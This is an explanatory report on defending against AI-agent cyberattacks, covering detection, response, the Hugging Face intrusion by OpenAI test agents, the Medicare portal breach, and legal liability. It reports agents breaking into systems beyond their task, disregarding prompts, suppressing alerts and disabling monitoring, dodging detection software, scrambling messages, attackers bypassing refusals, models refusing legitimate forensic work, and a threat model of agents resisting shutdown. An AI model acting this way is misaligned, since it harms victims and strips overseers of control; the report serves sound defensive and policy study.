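Computers keep logs of events such as logins and network connections. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete its logs, so security staff usually copy them to a central place. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends storing logs on a separate platform that defenders watch and protect from tampering.

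Software searches the logs for known signs of attack and for behaviour that is unusual for a particular account or machine. Harrow's label server normally does little except look up parcels, so an attempt to connect to payroll should raise an alert. To catch agents in particular, CISA suggests watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic.

Security staff can find it hard to tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose Harrow's machines log 200,000 events a day and a detection rule wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. Staff would get about 20 false alarms a day, and might well stop reading alarms closely before a real one arrived.

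Decoys, such as fake accounts or files that no employee has a reason to touch, cause far fewer false alarms. Suppose Harrow puts ten fake password files among the 10,000 files on its shared drive. An intruder who opens 100 files at random has about a 10 per cent chance of opening a decoy, but an agent that reads the whole drive is certain to open one unless it can recognise the fakes and avoid them.

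### Shutting an intruder out

Once staff confirm an intrusion, they disconnect the affected machines, cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild the machines from clean copies, in case the intruder has left a hidden way back. Hugging Face did all of this in July and also closed the flaws that had let the agents in.

Doing these jobs one at a time can fail. If Harrow cancels the dispatcher's password on Monday but leaves the trade-fair machine connected until Tuesday, the intruder has a day to steal another password. Agents make this worse because they can quickly set up many ways back in. Unit 42 describes an incident in which an attacker used agents to create overlapping routes through login keys, cloud accounts and the systems that build the victim's software. It advises defenders to close all such routes at once. If there are six and staff have a 90 per cent chance of finding each, they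 have a 53 per cent chance of finding them all.

Cancelling every stolen credential may not keep intruders out. According to noze, the agents inside Hugging Face took a signing key that let them make valid login tokens. They could have kept making them until the company replaced the key.

### An agent's pace and a defender's

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes a yearly estimate of dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so in a typical espionage case the record of how the intruder got in would already be gone.

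Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to 14 days largely to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for a long time, often in network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring. The rise doesn't mean that defenders in general got worse, and victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent. The 14-day median can't include intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, so the true median is probably longer.

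An attacker using agents can finish long before then. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports Microsoft's timings from an intrusion at an internet provider by an attacker using the agent framework CyberStrikeAI. Within seven minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, the operation was querying subscriber records. Within 13 minutes, it had put web shells on three more servers. When those servers could not connect directly to the outside, it turned one into a relay within minutes. The timings exclude any earlier preparation, and a person may have been guiding the operation.

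Defenders contained that intrusion within a few hours, which is fast by the usual standard. Part of the delay in any response is the time people take to decide what to do. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour (cited in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

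| Time | What happens in that time |
| --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | Attacker using CyberStrikeAI starts querying customer records |
| 13 minutes | The same attacker has web shells on three more servers |
| 1 hour | Staff may still be deciding whether to take a system offline |
| Under 6 hours | Agents plan, build and run the mass credential theft that Google reported in September, according to ITPro |
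| Under 13 hours | Agents go from one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several clusters |
| 14 days | Half of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases have noticed the intruder |
| 122 days | Half of the espionage victims have noticed |

These times are measured from different starting points, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A company that cut its detection time from 14 days to one day would still be far too late to stop a theft that starts within seven minutes.

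People can still save much of a large database during an intrusion, although Zorz concludes that one lasting minutes leaves no time for a response by humans alone. That conclusion is true of the first stolen records, but an agent copying Harrow's 500,000 customer records at ten a second would have only 36,000 of them, or about 7 per cent, after an hour.

Human criminals have sped up too. Often one group breaks in and passes the access to another, which then demands a ransom. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in. Mandiant therefore advises staff to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

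### How Hugging Face traced its intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. The AI-assisted detection worked, but late. The agents gained administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 39 hours later. According to noze's summary of the company's later technical report, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

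The company then ran AI agents over the full log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruding agents had done. It used them to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from activity meant to mislead. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Investigators had to decode the log as well as read it quickly, because the intruding agents had compressed and scrambled their messages. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after reproducing the scrambling key. Without that step, they could have left those remaining secrets in use.

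#### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading commercial models. It had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's, and noze named Claude Opus and Fable.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

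The safeguards put the defenders at a disadvantage because OpenAI had reduced them for the attacking agents. But the same kind of safeguard blocked requests from the operator in Zhuhai, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advises choosing and testing a model before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the test should use real malicious material, because a model that summarises ordinary logs may refuse to process logs that contain such material.

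Developers can also approve trusted defenders in advance to use less restricted models. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol only after the intrusion, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

#### A week without a name

Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of actions without learning who was responsible, or even which model the agents ran on.

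OpenAI discovered partly by accident that its own agents were involved in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) gives the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day Hugging Face made the intrusion public, without realising that its own agents were involved. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an attack on its internal systems and began cancelling the credentials its agents had used. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some that were for Hugging Face's systems, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them.

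It took a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off for anyone to learn whose they were, even though the responsible company was investigating and, unlike a criminal, was willing to come forward. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing who ran them, but during that week nobody could ask the operator what else the agents had reached.

### Whether agents are easy to catch

Google's researchers think current agent tools give up stealth for speed. Otto reports that these tools leave noisy traces even when they succeed. An agent may make hundreds of failed attempts, each of which can leave a line in a log. The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests looking for program accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

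Yet at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered during tests did not notice the intrusion. An agent's noisy activity helps defenders only if the system logs it and someone reads the logs.

Some attackers also steer their agents away from monitored machines. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a group it links to China. Starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. A person directed the agents, which changed route when blocked and deliberately avoided computers running detection software. A company with this software on most of its machines might therefore have seen very little of the attack.

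Agents can also hide in ordinary traffic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent their instructions and data through public websites that many companies use, so a filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would not have blocked the traffic. Unit 42 warns that attackers can take over a victim's AI services, where an agent's requests look like those of the staff.

Google's researchers see only the cases that somebody noticed, so nobody knows how many quiet agents there are.

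Attackers could also make a noisy agent quieter by slowing it down. If an alarm goes off at 100 failed logins an hour, an agent that needs 2,000 attempts can make 90 an hour and finish in about 22 hours. That is still quick compared with a median of 14 days, but it gives staff who are watching about a day to notice other signs of the attack. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* predicts that attackers will build custom, more targeted agent tools. The company sells security products, but the forecast is plausible because espionage groups already accept slow progress to stay hidden. Defenders should probably treat the present noise as temporary.

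### Automatic response

Software can respond without waiting for a person. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute and Britain's NCSC wrote in a joint post that AI could help defenders by blocking network traffic, isolating suspicious programs and withdrawing a user's access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An automatic system that recognised the first hostile command at the internet provider could have disconnected that server before the attacker got into any others. AI defenders also lowered attackers' success rates in experiments.

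But a false alarm does more harm when software acts on it. At Harrow, 20 false alarms a day would mean 20 machines or accounts wrongly disconnected. In a hospital, automatically cutting off the system that lists patients' allergies could do more harm than the intruder would have. An attacker could also cause such an outage on purpose. If Harrow disconnects any machine that sends suspicious traffic, an intruder could stop the lorries by sending some from the dispatch server.

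People can make the opposite mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue despite the alert of 27 June. Faster detection would not have helped, because the staff misjudged an alert they already had.

CISA advises organisations to name people who may carry out certain containment actions, and to approve and test those actions beforehand. Harrow could let software end a suspicious login session, since a dispatcher can log in again within a minute, but leave the decision to disconnect the customer database to the person on call, who would not have to wake a director for permission. A rehearsal might also show Harrow, before a real attack, that disconnecting the label server stops the billing program.

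### Organisations without security staff

None of this helps much at a small hospital where one technician looks after every computer and goes home at five. Small hospitals can no longer assume that attackers will think them too unimportant to study closely. Roth therefore recommends "defensive minimalism", which means letting outsiders reach only the services that people need for their jobs. This suits a hospital with no security staff because it doesn't have to monitor services it has switched off.

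Official advice also starts with the basics. After testing Claude Mythos Preview in April, the AI Security Institute told organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. The NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme includes similar measures. CISA urges organisations to begin by reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet. It suggests removing any machine they cannot patch quickly, or protecting it in some other way. For example, if a scanner's maker no longer issues updates, a hospital could put the scanner on a separate network that cannot be reached from the internet.

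The institute and the NCSC also see AI as a way to do some of the work that small organisations lack the staff to do, such as scanning for bad settings, testing whether a flaw is exploitable and sorting alerts. Somebody still has to fix what the scan finds. The hospital could pay an outside firm to do this and to watch its alerts at night, though that firm's access would need protecting too.

#### Evidence that the basics work

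Investigators' records support this indirectly. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from basic human and systemic failures. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches (2026) found that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and Mandiant's figure is 32 per cent. In Verizon's data, flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years.

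Many organisations were slow to fix such flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50 per cent more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, while the average time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days. Many organisations could plainly get safer without any new technology.

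Faster patching would not have prevented all of these break-ins. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out. Fast patching could still protect against most flaws, because a few very early attacks can pull the average down. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the average is also seven days before the patch, but an owner who patches within two days is protected against nine of the ten.

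Mandiant's and Verizon's figures cover 2025, before the strongest current models, and describe organisations that attackers got into. To measure how much the basics help, researchers would need to compare break-in rates at similar organisations with and without them. More recently, CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving agent tools in American government bodies and critical infrastructure, and encouragingly finds that the tools change neither attackers' methods nor the vulnerabilities they target. In the AI Security Institute's tests, however, hardening seems to have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so a hospital that does everything on the list could still be broken into by an attacker using a model as capable as Astra.

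For that case, the hospital needs a copy of its records that an intruder cannot change. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now deliberately target backups so that victims must either pay or rebuild everything. Mandiant advises keeping backups outside the organisation's normal login system, on storage where nobody can alter or delete them. A hospital with such a copy could restore its records even if nobody noticed the break-in until the morning, but the intruder would still have the patient data they had already copied.

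## What people still control and answer for

A hospital can keep a safe copy of its records, but it cannot control whether someone launches an agent that might attack it. The agent's operator decides that, and the model's developer has some influence over who can become an operator.

"People direct these tools" can mean that people cause the attacks, that people can stop them, or that people answer for them. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose a contractor sets an agent to test Harrow Freight's website, leaves the agent connected to the internet and boards a ten-hour flight. If the agent breaks into the firm that built the site, the contractor helped cause the break-in and may have to pay for the damage, but could not have stopped it from the plane.

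### What an operator decides

People have the most control over whether to start an agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran only because OpenAI launched them. This control is weaker when agents can create more agents, and it helps only if people are willing to refuse to start one. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking a service offline because of them.

An operator also writes the goal, but has much less control over how the agent pursues it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. On 19 June it failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

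Nobody had asked the agent in the Medicare breach to hack anything, so that breach is better evidence than the Hugging Face intrusion that an agent given an ordinary goal can break into a system. But the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

People can block an agent's attacks by restricting its permissions and network access. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That suits a test on practice software, but an agent researching medical spending needs to look things up. OpenAI could have limited it to a list of approved websites, though a sensible list would probably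 have included the Medicare portal. The agent got in through the portal's public page, without an account or password. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to restrict what the agent could send to a website as well as which websites it could visit.

Some safeguards work much better than others. METR has told the US Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Prompts do help, since ChatGPT's normal instructions and software greatly reduced the attacks when OpenAI tried them later. But an agent can disregard a prompt, as hundreds did in July. A monitor can at best slow down an agent that is able to switch it off, and in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts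 and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The operator can usually stop an agent by shutting down the machine or account it runs on, but only after noticing a reason to. The Medicare agent started and finished its work between about four and five in the morning, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a search through billions of past runs. Even an attentive operator can be slow compared with an agent. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions between hourly checks.

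### Who may use a capable model

Developers can keep a capable model away from most potential attackers. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. In November 2026 it released two versions of the same model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A security firm that looks after Harrow's network might qualify, but Harrow itself probably would not.

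For everyone else, the main protection is that commercial models refuse harmful requests. Attackers can get past these refusals, as the espionage group of 2025 did by lying about its purpose. Models can also refuse legitimate requests, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators even though they told the truth. A developer that runs its own model can at least learn from such mistakes, and it can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model.

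#### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model gives up all of those options on release. Training a model to refuse still has some effect, but anyone who has the model can often reverse it easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's testers had little need to do so, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and when it did, they asked again a few times.

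AISI measured how many months such models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. It compared the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
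| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI estimated from these results that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so defenders have less than a year by either estimate.

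If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, anyone will be able to download one as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra starting sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in ability. AISI found that one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, already performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, one of the summer's leading models.

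Restricting a closed model therefore mostly gives defenders more time. A few months is long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but probably not for a hospital to replace a scanner whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

#### Models that somebody else pays for

Attackers can also use a model through somebody else's account or computer. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent that researchers at the security company Symantec caught with a decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service on the internet. The agent tried to use the decoy as its model and, in doing so, sent the researchers its full set of instructions.

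The instructions covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, which would take nearly six days at one action every five seconds. The agent was to look for targets, exploit flaws, steal credentials, install programs that generate cryptocurrency, and reinfect machines their owners had cleaned. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so the researchers learned what the operator wanted the agent to do but not how well it would have done it.

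The agent's search for exposed AI services and stolen keys saves its operator money and hides the operator's identity. It also makes closing accounts less effective for the developer, because closing a stolen account cuts off a paying customer while the thief moves on to another account. A commercial model's safeguards still apply when an account is stolen, and the operator tried to get around them by presenting credential theft as ordinary software development. A key belonging to a security firm with access to a less restricted model would be more useful to a thief, so firms with such access need to guard it especially carefully.

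The owner of a hijacked service also has some control. If Harrow ran a model on its own server to answer customers' questions, requiring a login would keep this kind of agent from using it. Without a login, Harrow could end up paying for attacks on strangers.

### Why laws against hacking fit badly

Most hacking offences require that a person got into a computer without permission and had a particular state of mind, usually that they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted by Information Age, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent is not a person in law, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A prosecutor has to prove the state of mind of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw.

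Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require intent to be directed at any particular computer. Under a rule like that, the operator in Zhuhai could not escape blame by pointing out that the agent chose n8n, because the operator wanted the agent to break into something.

A person who loses control of an attack can still be convicted for it. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. He could not stop it, but a court convicted him anyway. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

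OpenAI's position is different because it wanted its agents to attack only practice software. Its staff had seen signs of trouble by late June, so a prosecutor might argue that they knew what could happen, but that is not the same as intending it. Offences that require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, would fit better.

### How negligence might fit

Negligence belongs to civil law, in which the injured party sues for compensation. The court decides whether the defendant owed others reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused a loss, whatever the defendant intended. The claimant generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm, but not the particular victim. The attack on the web firm would meet this test if Harrow's contractor could have foreseen that an agent built for hacking, left with an open connection, might attack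 somebody.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule for deciding what care is reasonable. A defendant should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose cutting a hacking test off from the internet costs $50,000, and a break-in would cost the victim $20 million. If the chance of a break-in is 1 per cent, *P* × *L* is $200,000, so it is careless to leave the connection open. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, *P* × *L* is $20,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so the rule does not require it.

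In a real case, the parties would mostly dispute *P*. Before the summer of 2026, a company could have argued that *P* was tiny or unknown. That argument is much harder to make after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta.

Negligence claims also have limits. The claimant must have suffered a loss, and the Medicare breach seems to have caused little direct damage. Courts in many countries are cautious about compensating strangers for purely financial losses. They may also reduce compensation if the victim was careless, and Hugging Face had given one account far too many rights. Victims also cannot sue an operator whom nobody can identify.

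### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which broadly means endangering the community at large. Much of the reasoning is similar to that of a negligence suit, although this is not one. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone.

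The state makes two main accusations against OpenAI. It says the company misled people by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. It also says the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that this made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic discovered those only after OpenAI had admitted its own.

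According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number means little without knowing how many runs there were. If 80 cases came from two billion runs, the rate would be one in 25 million. Even at that low rate, a company doing two billion runs should expect about 80 losses of control and has to prepare for them. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of a break-in anywhere in the testing programme, rather than in a single run.

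OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. His claim about other labs is largely accurate, but it may not help much in court, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying one was not yet standard practice. The improvements since July are better evidence of what OpenAI does now than of what it did before the attack.

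The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question. The state also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The penalty would be $1.75 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The case has just begun, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

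### Australia's response

OpenAI has not disputed that its agent broke into the Medicare portal. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. It told Information Age that the models had taken "actions we did not intend". In effect, OpenAI admits the unauthorised access but not the intent, which Hattie expects a prosecutor to find hard to prove.

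Much of the anger in Australia was about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. It had documented the intrusion by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks but not a novel incident like this one.

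On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider changes to criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it was responsible for developing did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

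This offence would avoid the problem of intent by bringing something like the negligence test into criminal law. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". As worded, the proposal covers the company that develops a model, but it might not cover a freight company that carelessly runs somebody else's. It also does not define reasonable steps for the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot supervise the people who download it.

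None of this is law yet. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials consider mandatory reporting, but it does not require it or set a start date. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Walsh has called for Australia to prosecute OpenAI. Reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, but he did not answer directly.

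### Tool or threat actor

In security, a "threat actor" is the person or group behind an attack. In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, argued that an AI agent could one day become one itself. Its report covers highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could do the work of tens of experienced hackers for months. The researchers who wrote it warn in Just Security that operators could lose control of such an agent and accidentally create "a threat actor in its own right."

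The paper describes several ways an operator could lose control of an agent. A design flaw could let the agent drift from its goal, an adversary could take it over, or many agents could interact in ways nobody had anticipated. A very capable agent might then coordinate copies of itself, obtain the computing power it needs and resist attempts to shut it down. The abilities that let it evade a victim's defences would also help it evade its operator. The paper describes this outcome as unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

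Critics object that such language excuses the people responsible. The California complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and blames OpenAI's decisions. Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne told Information Age that calling the Medicare agent "misaligned" is a bit disingenuous, because developers program models to overcome obstacles. A more practical objection is that an agent needs a model and computers to run on, and whoever controls those can switch it off.

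The agent Symantec caught partly answers the practical objection, because it was designed to run on strangers' models and generate cryptocurrency. An agent that ran entirely on other people's machines might continue until their owners removed it, even if police arrested its operator and seized the operator's server. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated in ways OpenAI had not planned, which is another part of what the institute describes. But a person wrote the instructions for the agent Symantec caught and stood to collect the money, and OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers. No publicly known agent has combined these abilities and kept itself running against its operator's wishes.

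People on both sides of this dispute often treat control and responsibility as the same thing, but known cases already separate them.

| Case | How people caused it | Who could have stopped it | Who has answered for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exploit_agent | An operator wanted break-ins | The operator | No arrest reported |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI started a hacking test, but the agents chose the victim | OpenAI, which had several warnings | OpenAI faces a lawsuit in California |
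| Medicare breach | OpenAI set a research task, but the agent decided to break in | OpenAI, had anyone been watching | OpenAI has apologised; no charges announced |

Today's AI agents are tools in the sense that people should answer for what they do. An agent cannot pay compensation or go to prison, and even one that nobody could stop would have an operator or developer who had made decisions about it. But calling an agent a tool misleadingly suggests that the user controls where it goes. A company planning its defences would do better to think of an agent as an intruder that may choose its own targets, whoever is legally to blame.

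It could still become hard to establish who was responsible for an agent if it kept running after any record of who had launched it was gone. The institute's report expresses doubt that governments will agree to ban highly autonomous agents, given how useful they would be to states. It also argues that technical safeguards will not be enough, since these agents are "designed explicitly to subvert such safeguards". It recommends that the United States require approval by senior officials and a written risk assessment before using such an agent in a high-risk operation. That would not help anybody stop an agent that had escaped control, but it would leave a record of who had decided to use it.
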